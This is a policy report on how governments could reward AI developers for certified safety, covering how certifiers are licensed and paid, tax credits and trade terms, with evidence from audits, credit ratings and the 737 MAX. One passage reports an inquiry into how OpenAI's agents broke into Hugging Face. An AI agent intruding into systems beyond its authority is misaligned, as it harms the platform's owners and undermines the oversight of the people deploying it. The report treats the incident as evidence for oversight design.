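| Who can overrule a finding | The agency's superiors; the developer can also release the model regardless | Nobody can rewrite the report, but the Commerce Department can order another assessment | A board that the members choose |
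| If staff or time run short | The developer may release without the evaluation | The duty to hire a certifier does not start until one has a licence and spare capacity | Inspections wait or get shorter unless members pay more |

With so few applicants, an agency looks like the better choice if it can hire the people it needs. American legislators have mostly favoured independent organisations instead. In September 2026, California's governor signed one law under which the state will recognise independent verification organizations (IVOs) and another that requires AI auditors to register. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, neither law requires a developer to get an audit. An expert report that the governor released on 18 November recommends going further, though its recommendations are not law. According to Random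 Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set the baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout training and release.

### How the FRONTIER Act would license certifiers

The FRONTIER Act, a bill pending in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets out a detailed procedure for licensing independent verification organizations (IVOs). An under secretary at the Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to write the rules, and organizations could then apply.

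The main part of the application is a plan explaining which tests and measurements the applicant will use to judge a developer's framework, management and safeguards. The plan also covers how the applicant will prescribe corrections, check that the developer makes them, and update its methods as the technology changes. The applicant also names its subcontractors and gives its staff's technical qualifications. Because the government licenses each firm together with its method, two IVOs could lawfully use quite different tests. This allows IVOs to develop better methods, but it also lets developers choose an IVO with more lenient tests.

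The applicant must then demonstrate its independence from the AI industry. The department's rules would require IVOs to disclose their funding and revenue and to audit their own staff and leaders for conflicts. The bill sets no limit on industry money, which is awkward because each very large developer must "retain" an IVO. For the simpler yearly audit of large developers, the bill forbids the auditor and developer from holding a financial interest in each other and bans fees that depend on the result. It leaves the equivalent details for IVOs to the department.

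Before granting a licence, the department must also find that every element of the plan is "adequate to ensure" that the models the IVO assesses meet the bill's standard, under which benefits outweigh catastrophic risk. Probably no one could promise this today. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the settings tested. An official who applied the requirement strictly might license nobody, but applying it leniently would make the finding meaningless.

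A licensed IVO gets timely access to unredacted documents, staff and systems. The developer may impose reasonable security rules, and the IVO must disclose any important limits on what it could see. The IVO sends its regular reports to the department and the developer at the same time, so the government does not have to wait for a version the developer has approved. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will fix, and the IVO has seven more days to give its opinion on whether the plan is enough.

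If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary can order a halt. Otherwise the IVO cannot stop a release. The bill sets daily fines for violations of the assessment rules, such as refusing access or failing to report, but it does not list ignoring a recommended correction among them.

The department would have to revoke a licence if it found any of the following:

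- The plan was materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departed from the plan badly enough to impair its work.
- A change compromised its independence from the industry.
- Models it verified failed to achieve acceptable risk mitigation.
- New technology made its methods obsolete.
- It broke its other duties under the assessment rules.

Under the ground concerning failed models, an IVO can lose its licence over a bad result even if it followed its plan faithfully. It can keep the licence only by showing that it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate correction, and that the developer's failure to make that correction was to blame. IVOs therefore have a strong reason to put warnings in writing, but they may also be tempted to recommend every correction they can think of to protect themselves if something goes wrong.

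The threat of revocation must be the main check on licensed IVOs, because the bill would shield them from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence that an IVO caused it by wilful misconduct. Some protection is understandable, since few small nonprofits would risk a billion-dollar claim. But this shield would remove a penalty for carelessness that, unlike revocation, does not depend on an official's willingness to act.

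Finally, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, would review the assessor market every year. It would count the licensed IVOs, judge whether they could meet demand, look for barriers to new ones, and evaluate their independence from the industry. The first review would be due within a year of enactment, possibly only six months after the licensing rules, so few IVOs might be licensed by then. Later reviews could warn Congress that there were too few IVOs or that they were too close to the industry, but the bill would not let the office withdraw a licence.

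### Too few assessors

Licensing does not create assessors. In Carnegie's November 2026 report, Ziosi and the other contributors treat the supply of assessors as an unsolved problem and conclude that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. The contributors' own job changes give an idea of how small the field is. By the time the report appeared, one writer had moved to Anthropic, another had moved to California's emergency services office, and an adviser had joined OpenAI.

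The best-known assessor of frontier models is probably METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) puts its full-time staff at fewer than 50. METR's funding is growing quickly. It announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Vals AI, a commercial evaluator, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026. Training people who can tell when a developer's explanation is wrong will take longer, and according to Hatheway, most people who already have this skill work for the labs.

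The quality of outside assessments is a separate problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the founding framework of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), concludes that even the best ones lack features that are standard in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a system up to continuous checking that would hold up even against deception. A certificate could state which level its holder reached, to distinguish a two-week inspection from a year of close monitoring.

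Demand for auditors will soon rise even without a reward scheme. Starting in 2028, Illinois audits will cover frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A reward scheme that opened that year would compete for the same few auditors.

### When the developer hires its examiner

Assessors already feel pressure because they want to be invited back. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the auditor registration law, says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." An examiner under this pressure can repeatedly give the client the benefit of the doubt, even without taking a bribe.

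Suppose, with invented figures, that a certifier has five clients that each pay it $8M a year. If it fails one, that client leaves and the certifier keeps $32M of business. If it wrongly passes the client, it keeps all $40M unless the government discovers the error and revokes its licence, which would leave it with nothing. Passing the client is more profitable on average whenever the chance of losing the licence is below 20%. A certifier with only one client would also lose all its business by honestly failing that client, so the threat of revocation hardly deters it. A market with five developers may well contain such certifiers.

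Certifiers can be tied to developers by more than fees. Koivula and Tlaie note that assessors recruited from AI companies may still hold shares that they cannot yet sell, and that others may hope for a job at a company they examine. An assessor may also need the developer's equipment. METR took no payment for its inquiry into how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026. But according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), the inquiry used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI supplied free. Evaluators who take no industry money can still face doubts about their independence. Some critics object to evaluators' close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with strong views on AI risk, as Curi reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026).

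### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on paying examiners comes from factory audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Gujarat requires many polluting plants to commission a yearly environmental audit from a private firm and send the results to the state pollution board. Traditionally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year experiment, run with the board, that changed how auditors were chosen and paid.

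Researchers randomly chose 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat for a new auditing system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, so the plants could no longer choose their own. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, whatever they reported. Independent technical teams repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants soon after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these repeat measurements. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

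Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the legal limit for particulate matter in their chimney smoke, while the researchers' own measurements put the figure at 59%. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported truthfully more often when the plant wasn't paying them. This makes it unlikely that the experiment had simply attracted more honest auditors.

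Pollution at the treated plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which is modest relative to the large differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of action by the board once it received credible readings.

Because the experiment was randomized, the researchers can attribute these effects to the new system with unusual confidence. But they changed several things together, so they cannot tell how much random assignment of auditors, central payment or back-checks would achieve alone.

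### Credit ratings and the 737 MAX

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and the seller of a bond normally chooses the agency and pays for the grade. Moody's began charging sellers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' grades for the same bonds. Moody's graded more generously while it alone charged sellers, and the gap disappeared once Standard & Poor's charged them too. This comparison isolates the effect of payment better than the Gujarat evidence does, although it was not a randomised experiment.

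In its 2011 report, the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's gave its top grade to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and eventually downgraded 83% of those it had given that grade during the year. How the rating agencies were paid only partly explains this. Their models also badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country, a mistake that an agency with no conflict of interest could also have made, and their staff struggled with the volume of work.

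Regulation made the problem worse by attaching privileges to high credit ratings. Many banks and funds could hold certain bonds, or hold them on better terms, only if the rating was high enough, so they had a reason to want a high rating even if it was wrong. A tax credit for certified developers would create the same incentive, and the taxpayer, who loses most from a false certificate, would have no say in the certification.

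The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets approved manufacturers, including Boeing, appoint their own employees to check designs on its behalf. Boeing's 737 MAX went through this system with flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

Investigators for the House transportation committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, and that some of the Boeing employees who represented the agency had failed to pass on what they knew. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of those representatives who responded reported undue pressure. The committee also found cases where FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers, and honest examiners are not much use if their superiors can quietly overrule them. The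 two 737 MAX crashes show how a regulator can lose track of a design it has formally approved, but they are not proof that delegation always fails. Commercial flying became very safe while the FAA relied on it.

AI companies have promised to embed outside evaluators in their offices. According to CNBC, Anthropic is paying for staff from Accenture's AI business to do this, though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Embedded evaluators can learn much more than visitors, but they depend on employees being willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026, and two of them believe it was because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Either way, other OpenAI employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

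### What would work with only a few assessors

Central payment would be quite easy to adapt to AI. Five developers could pay into a fund in proportion to the number of models they submit, and the fund could pay every certifier a fixed fee. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pool money in this way. The group's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single institution to accredit and fund evaluators.

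Random assignment would be harder for frontier models. If only three bodies can examine them, a developer can build close relationships with all three, and a team that specialises in biology cannot replace one that specialises in hacking. But most of the benefit probably comes from taking the choice away from the developer. Even with only two certifiers, a random draw means that failing a company does not reduce a certifier's chance of future work. An agency could instead choose the certifier itself, though it would then need protection from political favouritism.

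The comparison with Gujarat is weakest on back-checks. An inspector can remeasure a chimney's smoke and compare the result with a legal limit, but no instrument measures the true probability that a model will help someone start an epidemic. A second team can still confirm that an attack works, that the first team ran the tests it described, and that the developer gave the first team the access claimed. It cannot confirm that the two teams tested for the right things, and in this respect assessing AI is more like rating mortgage bonds than sampling smoke.

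Random rechecks could also fail to catch a poor certifier when there are few models to check. If developers submitted 20 models a year, an agency rechecked four at random, and a certifier passed one bad model, there would be an 80% chance that model would not be rechecked. Rechecking part of every assessment would be wiser. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department order extra assessments to reproduce earlier findings, which comes close to a back-check. But the department would not have to use this power, and the bill does not require a different IVO to do the extra assessments.

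A government that has licensed only two certifiers will also hesitate to shut one down, even with clear grounds. It could keep a small team of its own examiners as a reserve, and they would also be able to understand the private certifiers' reports. Khan considers a hybrid of public and private assessment reasonable if the number of models grows.

### Safeguards in order of the evidence

1. **Assign the certifier, pay it a fixed fee from a common fund, and recheck its work.** Only this combination has a randomised experiment behind it. Since nobody knows which part did most in Gujarat, a government should adopt all of them together.
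2. **If that is impossible, at least stop the developer from paying its certifier directly.** The history of bond ratings supports this, although the agencies' faulty models show how much it leaves unsolved.
3. **Keep expert staff in government, and let examiners report to them without going through the company.** The evidence is the detailed investigation of the 737 MAX, a single case with no comparison group. The government should also publish its reasons whenever it overrules its own experts.
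4. **Ban shareholdings and impose waiting periods between jobs.** Koivula and Tlaie cite research on financial auditing in which incentives of this kind biased auditors towards management, but that is not proof that a particular ban works. California's registration law stops an auditor from assigning anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the same company in the previous 12 months. It was a sensible choice, though nothing shows that 12 months is long enough.
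5. **Let several assessors examine the same model and publish what they find.** More than 200 researchers and evaluators asked for this in a letter in September 2026, along with full editorial control and the same access that a company gives its own safety staff. This is informed professional opinion, and nobody has yet measured the effect on AI assessments.
6. **Revoke the licence of a certifier whose verified models prove unsafe.** This has the least evidence. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron, had its whole business at stake and still overlooked signs of fraud at a valuable client. It collapsed soon after Enron did.

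## Designing a tax credit

A company subtracts a tax credit from the tax it owes, so a $10M credit is worth $10M to any company with a tax bill of at least that size. An exemption of the same size is worth much less, because it only reduces the company's taxable income. Two American proposals would use credits to encourage safer AI. Neither is law, and no bill appears to be based on either.

### ARI's credit for safety research

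ARI proposes a tax credit for developers worth 25% of their spending on qualifying safety research, provided they spend more than the year before, publish their findings and keep a public safety framework. The US Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the credit.

In March 2025, Axios reported that the group was about to press Republicans to include the credit in that year's budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate could pass with a simple majority. The law Congress passed in July contained no such credit.

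ARI also recommended that the credit expire after ten years, which would give companies time to plan and make Congress review the results. The expiry date might have little effect, since Congress created the general US research credit as a temporary measure in 1981, extended it more than a dozen times and made it permanent in 2015.

In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel explains the proposal on ARI's behalf. He limits it to developers of frontier models and adds a useful requirement that the safety framework state what the developer will do if a model crosses a danger threshold. In his example, a fictional developer called Matrix has $1 billion in pre-tax income and spends $40 million on qualifying research, so at the 25% rate its credit is $10 million.

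But Haykel then describes the $10M as the part of Matrix's income that becomes exempt from tax. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, Matrix would owe $210M without any incentive. A credit would reduce its bill to $200M. An exemption would leave it paying 21% of $990M, or $207.9M, so it would save only $2.1M. The government would then cover about 5% of the cost of the research instead of 25%. Haykel offers the exemption as one example of how the incentive could work and calls it a credit everywhere else, so this is probably loose wording, but the same wording in a statute would cost Matrix $7.9M a year.

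The credit would add to existing rules that are already generous. Companies can deduct domestic research costs immediately, a provision the congressional Joint Economic Committee lists as now permanent. They can also claim the general research credit, which Compute Law Blog's *Research and development tax rules for AI companies* puts at up to 20% of research spending above a base amount, or 14% under a simplified method.

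These rules treat safety research and capability research alike. Before the general credit, a dollar of either costs a profitable company 79 cents after the deduction. ARI's credit would reduce the cost of a dollar of safety research to 54 cents. Under current law, though, a company that claims the general credit must give up part of its deduction. If Congress applied the same rule to ARI's credit, the cost would be about 59 cents.

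### A wider package

*Racing to Safety*, a 2026 SMU Law Review article by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, proposes a research credit and a credit for people and businesses that buy safe AI products. The government would also recapture tax benefits from developers that prove unsafe and spend the money on public safety work. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel chose the tax code because it can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable, which they think suits a government determined to win a race with China.

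Doron Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron, reviewed a 2025 draft of the article and describes its measures in more detail. The research credit would cover alignment research, testing against attackers, staff training in secure design, and interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output. Officials would start with broad, verifiable categories of spending and refine them as the field matured. The draft argued that waiting for perfect measurements would favour capability research in the meantime.

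The draft also included tax surcharges for preventable dangers, such as deploying a system that foreseeably harms critical infrastructure. Recapture only takes back credits a company has claimed, so surcharges would also reach companies that never claimed any. If a developer claimed $10 million and its model then caused $2 billion in damage, recapture would cost it only $10 million.

Narotzki and coauthors accept that the package would be hard to run. There is no agreed way to measure AI safety, the IRS may lack the expertise to judge technical claims, and companies could lobby for weaker standards or move abroad to escape the penalties. A certifier would solve part of the expertise problem by deciding whether a project counted as safety research, so the IRS would only have to check that the company had spent the money.

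### Paying the buyer

Arbel suggests a tax credit of, say, 10% of what a customer spends on tokens (fragments of text, the unit in which developers usually bill) from a certified system. A business that spent $1M on a certified model would owe $100,000 less in tax. In the draft that Narotzki reviewed, a system would qualify by meeting standards such as those of NIST, the US standards agency, or ISO, an international standards body.

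A developer gains nothing from the buyer's credit by relabelling ordinary spending as safety spending, because the credit depends on sales. The credit could also be very large. If a developer sold $10 billion of certified services a year to buyers who pay tax, those buyers would receive $1 billion, a hundred times what Matrix gets for its research. The developer could keep part of that by raising its prices. A false certificate would also be worth far more, so the certifier would have to catch more cheats to deter them.

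Much of the money would reward purchases that businesses would have made anyway. Suppose they already buy $8 billion of certified services and the credit persuades them to switch another $1 billion from uncertified ones. The government then pays $900M in credits on $9 billion of purchases, only $1 billion of which switched because of the credit. If every leading developer already holds a certificate, the credit just subsidises the use of AI.

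Arbel models his proposal on the American tax advantages for energy-efficient appliances and vehicles. He argues that foreign manufacturers redesigned their products to qualify, so the United States in effect exported its standards without a treaty, but he does not measure this effect. Boomhower and Davis (2014) raise doubts about the value for money of a related programme, Mexican subsidies for replacing old appliances. They compared households just on either side of the eligibility limits and found that most participants would have taken part for a much smaller subsidy.

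Arbel would revise the certification requirements once or twice a year, which could keep them ahead of what developers already do. Buyers would then need to know whether they lose the credit if their supplier fails a new requirement partway through a contract. The credit would not benefit people who use free chatbots. Universities and public agencies, which generally pay no income tax, would need a cash payment instead.

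### What counts as new research

Suppose Matrix spent $39M on safety research last year and spends $40M this year. ARI's memo does not specify whether the credit would apply to the whole $40M or only to the $1M increase. In Haykel's example, the 25% credit applies to the whole amount, so Matrix would receive $10M after increasing its spending by $1M. If the credit applied only to the increase, Matrix would receive $0.25M.

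Haykel argues that the condition ensures the credit supports new investment and does not subsidise existing work, but in his own example it fails to do this. Once Matrix spends slightly more than last year, the government pays a quarter of everything, including the $39M that Matrix might have spent without the credit.

Paying only on the increase creates a different problem, which the United States encountered with its 1981 research credit. It paid 25% of research spending above the company's average for the previous three years. An extra dollar of research earned 25 cents straight away, but it also raised the average for each of the next three years by a third of a dollar. The company therefore lost about 8.3 cents of credit in each of those years. If it discounted future money at 10% a year, its gain was

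25 − 8.33 × (1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + 1/1.1³) ≈ 4.3 cents.

A 25% credit gave a company with steadily growing research an incentive of little more than 4%, because the credit's base was a rolling average of the company's recent research spending. In 1989, Congress replaced it with a base that did not depend on recent spending.

With a one-year baseline, the effect is even stronger, because the whole dollar counts against the company the next year. The table assumes that Matrix spent $39M in each of the past three years, discounts at 10% and continues to spend more than its baseline.

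| Rule | Credit on $40M | Lasting gain from one more dollar of research |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of all spending, if it exceeds last year's | $10M | 25 cents, but Matrix must beat a higher figure next year |
| 25% of the increase over last year | $0.25M | 2.3 cents |
| 25% of the increase over the three-year average | $0.25M | 4.3 cents |
| 25% of the increase over a fixed $39M | $0.25M | 25 cents |

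Companies can also exploit a one-year baseline by varying their spending. If Matrix alternated between spending $20M and $60M a year, it would still average $40M, but a credit on the increase would pay it $10M every second year for no additional research.

Paying only for increases in spending over the previous year discourages a sudden effort. If Matrix discovered a serious flaw in its models and spent $80M on fixing it, it would get nothing the following year unless it spent more than $80M that year too. A developer would do better to raise its spending a little every year.

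A fixed baseline avoids these problems. The government should base it on past years, or companies will postpone research to lower it. It should also count affiliates together, so that a developer cannot escape its baseline by moving its safety team into a new subsidiary with no history. A fixed figure becomes less meaningful as a company grows, however, and after ten years of rapid growth $39M might be trivial.

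The government could instead base the credit on the share of research spending that goes to safety. Matrix might receive 25% of any safety spending above 2% of its total research budget. If that budget were $2 billion, the baseline would be $40 million, and each further dollar of safety research would earn the full 25 cents. The baseline would rise only if Matrix increased its total research budget. This fits Arbel's aim of influencing how a rich company divides its resources, but auditors would have to make sure that Matrix did not understate that budget.

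### Developers that make a loss

An ordinary credit is worth little to a developer that loses money, because a company with no profit owes no tax for the credit to reduce. US companies can generally carry unused business credits forward for 20 years, but the delay reduces their value. If a developer first owes tax in eight years and discounts at 10% a year, a $10M credit is worth about $4.7M today.

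Haykel mentions in a footnote that the credit could instead be refundable, transferable or tradable. If it were refundable, the government would pay the company in cash when the credit exceeded its tax bill. Since 2023, American clean energy producers have been able to sell some of their credits to profitable companies, usually at a discount of several per cent. A loss-making developer that sold its $10M credit at 93 cents on the dollar would receive $9.3M. The general research credit offers loss-making companies limited help, because small start-ups can use it against payroll taxes, according to Compute Law Blog.

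Cash refunds make the credit more useful to new developers, but they also attract false claims. The British tax authority checked a random sample of research claims for 2020–21 and estimated that error and fraud made up 24.4% of the cost of its scheme for small and medium-sized companies, which pays cash to loss-makers. The figure was 3.6% for the scheme used mainly by large companies. Cash refunds explain only part of the gap, since small companies also keep poorer records and often rely on agents who earn a share of the claim. A refundable AI credit should still pay out only after the certifier has looked at the research.

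### A small sum for a frontier developer

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of dollars making their systems more powerful for every dollar they spend on safety. At a ratio of 100 to 1, a developer that spends $40 million on safety research spends $4 billion on capabilities. The $10 million credit would pay for less than one day of capabilities work, so it is unlikely to persuade a company to delay a launch.

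Arbel would answer that $10M should be compared with the safety team's own budget, where it is a lot of money. But a credit covers only a fraction of the cost, so the company needs other reasons to fund most of the research. A developer with a research budget of $3.3 billion a year would be near the spending at which the FRONTIER Act would classify it as very large. If it spent 1.5% of that budget on safety, it would spend about $50M. Raising the share to 20%, the proportion of computing power that OpenAI once promised its safety team, would cost about another $610M. A 25% credit on the increase would return about $150M, and the company would have to cover the other $460M with money it could have spent on better models.

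If Congress raised the rate to 75%, the company would pay only about $150M of the increase itself, but relabelling would also become three times as profitable.

### What the orphan drug credit achieved

Arbel and the draft article use the Orphan Drug Act of 1983 as a model. The law gave drug companies a tax credit for 50% of the cost of clinical trials for rare diseases, and Congress later cut the rate to 25%. Arbel points to the hundreds of treatments for these diseases approved since the law passed. He argues that the drug companies already had enough money, and that the credit changed where they spent it.

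The number of approvals does not isolate the effect of the credit. The same law gave each approved orphan drug seven years without competition from the same drug for that disease, which could easily be worth more than a tax break. Genetics also advanced greatly in those decades. Yin (2008) examined new clinical trials for a large set of rare diseases and found that the law produced a significant and lasting increase for the more common ones, but only a temporary increase for the least common.

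The law apparently had the most effect where a company could expect a reasonable number of customers. An AI safety credit might have a similar bias, encouraging research that is already almost profitable, such as protection against hackers, much more than research that mainly benefits the public.

Some companies may also have received more help than they needed. Humira, for years the world's best-selling drug, has held orphan status for several of its less common uses. Eyal-Cohen, who also publishes as Mirit Eyal, seems to have become interested in this problem. *2026 Mirit Eyal CV* (Eyal, 2026) lists a paper in progress called *Clawing Back the Orphan Drug Windfall*.

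The orphan drug credit offers a good administrative model. A company must first ask the Food and Drug Administration to designate the drug, and can claim the credit only for trials done after the designation. An expert agency therefore decides which drugs qualify before the tax authority sees a claim. An AI certifier could approve safety projects in advance in the same way, but its job would be harder, because the drug agency can count patients and later see whether the treatment works.

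### Relabelling in China

The best evidence on relabelling comes from a Chinese scheme much like a reward for certified AI developers. China certifies companies as high-technology enterprises and taxes their profits at 15% instead of the usual 25%. To qualify, a company must meet several conditions, including a minimum ratio of research spending to sales. From 2008 this minimum was 6% for small companies, 4% for medium-sized ones and 3% for large ones.

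A company just below its minimum could save more in tax than it would spend on the extra research needed to qualify. Imagine a large company with sales of 1 billion yuan, profits of 100 million and research spending of 25 million. Another 5 million of research would bring its research spending up to 3% of sales and save it 10 million in tax each year.

*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu, 2021) uses Chinese tax records to study how companies responded to a tax cut that required a minimum level of research spending. Unusually many companies reported spending just above the minimum for their size, and unusually few reported slightly less. Some of the increase was real, but companies just above the minimum also reported suspiciously low administrative costs of other kinds, which suggests that they had relabeled ordinary office expenses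 as research.

The researchers then fitted a model of company behaviour to these patterns. They estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported research spending. They also estimated that doubling a company's research would raise its productivity by 9%, so the real research had some value. These figures depend on the model, because nobody directly observed which invoices were false.

Arbel calls relabelling the most serious objection to a safety credit, and proposes attestation and audits to limit it. He also argues that it would be irrational for companies to risk their reputations on elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy into capability research. The Chinese evidence weakens this argument, because a company that can record an existing expense under a more profitable heading does not need an elaborate scheme.

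Companies could find it easier to relabel other spending as AI safety than Chinese companies found it to relabel spending as research. A tax inspector can tell a laboratory from an office, but safety and capabilities work often share the same engineers and computers. Training a model on human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research and is now a standard way to make chatbots more useful. Matrix could spend $500M on such training, attribute 8% of it to safety and claim a $10M credit without doing anything new.

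Chen and colleagues simulated other policies and found that a reward with a spending threshold worked better than an ordinary credit where relabelling was common. An ordinary credit pays for every relabelled dollar, whereas a company facing a threshold has no reason to relabel more than it needs to qualify. A company that has reached the threshold also gains nothing from spending more, but a government that distrusts developers' accounts might reasonably accept that disadvantage.

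### When developers are racing

A safety subsidy can have side effects if developers are racing to build the most capable model. Researchers have studied this with formal models because there is no direct evidence.

In the model of Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance relative to rivals gives it a better chance of winning a fixed prize, but a disaster destroys the prize and harms everyone. The main equations are

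p = B·Xₚ^β and s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ).

Here p is performance, s is the probability that the developer avoids a disaster, and Xₚ and Xₛ are the amounts of computing it uses for performance and safety. A and B measure how productive the developer is, while α and β describe how quickly safety and performance, respectively, improve with more computing. The most important number is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

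If a subsidy makes all computing cheaper for identical developers, the risk of disaster rises whenever θ is greater than α/β. For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer doubles its computing for both safety and performance. The odds of avoiding disaster then change by a factor of 2^(0.5 − 0.5θ). They improve by about 19% if θ is 0.5, but worsen by about 16% if θ is 1.5, because in that case the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes.

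Helping only one developer has less predictable results. A small subsidy can make disaster more likely, but a large enough one makes it arbitrarily unlikely, because the recipient no longer has to fear its rivals and can concentrate on safety. When safety becomes much harder as performance rises, helping the more productive developer is usually better than helping its weaker competitor, though in some cases it is best to help neither.

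Subsidising the more careful developer can also backfire, because its rival may cut corners to catch up and the careful developer may be unable to offset the added risk. Jensen and colleagues find that helping a developer that takes safety much more seriously than its rival is typically beneficial if only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If the developer is only somewhat more careful, the subsidy often reduces safety. These are patterns they found by solving their model numerically for many sets of values, and they have not been proven to hold in general.

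These results concern cheaper computing for any purpose. A credit that paid only for real safety research would be different, but developers relabelling other work as safety research would turn it into something close to a general subsidy. In a summary of the work, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen judges that a discount for developers that pass a safety audit is "probably much better" than simply changing prices. The paper does not test that idea, but it cites Han and colleagues (2021), who compared taxes on unsafe development with subsidies for safe development. Both reduced risk under some conditions, but only the taxes could hold back innovation too much.

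Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which reduces the risk of catastrophe but slows the company down. In their model, when the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

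In the model, each company expects to gain from achieving AGI as long as the number of companies stays below a critical level. Above that level, companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI closer. According to an account by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), it may also make AGI safer when there are few companies, because they can spend more on both speed and safety. When there are many companies, the extra resources make AGI more dangerous.

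A credit with a poor baseline gives companies extra money they can spend however they like. A $10 million credit would have a negligible effect on the AI race. A buyer's credit worth $1 billion a year might matter, particularly if competition let developers use it to finance larger models.

Even money actually spent on safety can speed up a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three identical developers as AI automates more and more of AI research. Each developer starts by using 5% of its computing for safety, 50% for capability research, and the rest for serving customers. The model assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The results are therefore useful for comparing policies, but not for estimating how likely a catastrophe is.

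If every developer has to double its safety share to 10%, capability research rises to 58.9% and the risk falls to 67.5%. At a safety share of 25%, capability research rises to 75% and the risk falls to 53.6%. The developers speed up because better safety makes speed less dangerous. If they also all had to follow the best common limit on capability research, the risk would be 4.1%.

The 25% case is not very realistic. Gan's model leaves out revenue from customers, so the developers use all their remaining computing for capability research and serve no customers. In a real company, more safety work might also take computing away from capability research, which would slow the race. Gan ran a separate test in which safety research became more productive, as it might if a credit paid for better methods. Faster racing then cancelled between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

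## Designing preferential trade terms

A tax credit affects only companies that pay tax to the government offering it. A careless developer abroad can ignore it, and so can the government responsible for supervising that developer. Trade terms can influence both, because developers want foreign customers and chips, and their governments want them to have these.

A government can let certified sellers trade freely in its market while others pay a charge or stay out. It can offer access to the advanced chips on which developers train frontier models. It can also offer faster handling at the border, with fewer inspections and less paperwork.

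| Offer | Who the member would be | Status for AI at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Market access | Usually a country | Proposal |
| Advanced chips | A country, a company or a single data centre | US export rules are law, but they do not depend on a safety certificate |
| Faster border handling | A company | Law for ordinary cargo, with no known version for responsible AI developers |

Faster border handling would help with the servers a developer's model runs on, especially if it included a quicker export licence. It would do little for the model itself, the developer's main product, since it reaches foreign customers over the internet.

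### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave national regulators to supervise firms. To be certified, a country would have to write the organization's minimum standards into its own law and show that it could enforce them.

In the version they sketch, the country would license frontier models, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Their example threshold for models is 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the one in the FRONTIER Act. Governments would have to negotiate this number from scratch. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals of this kind and found thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold difference.

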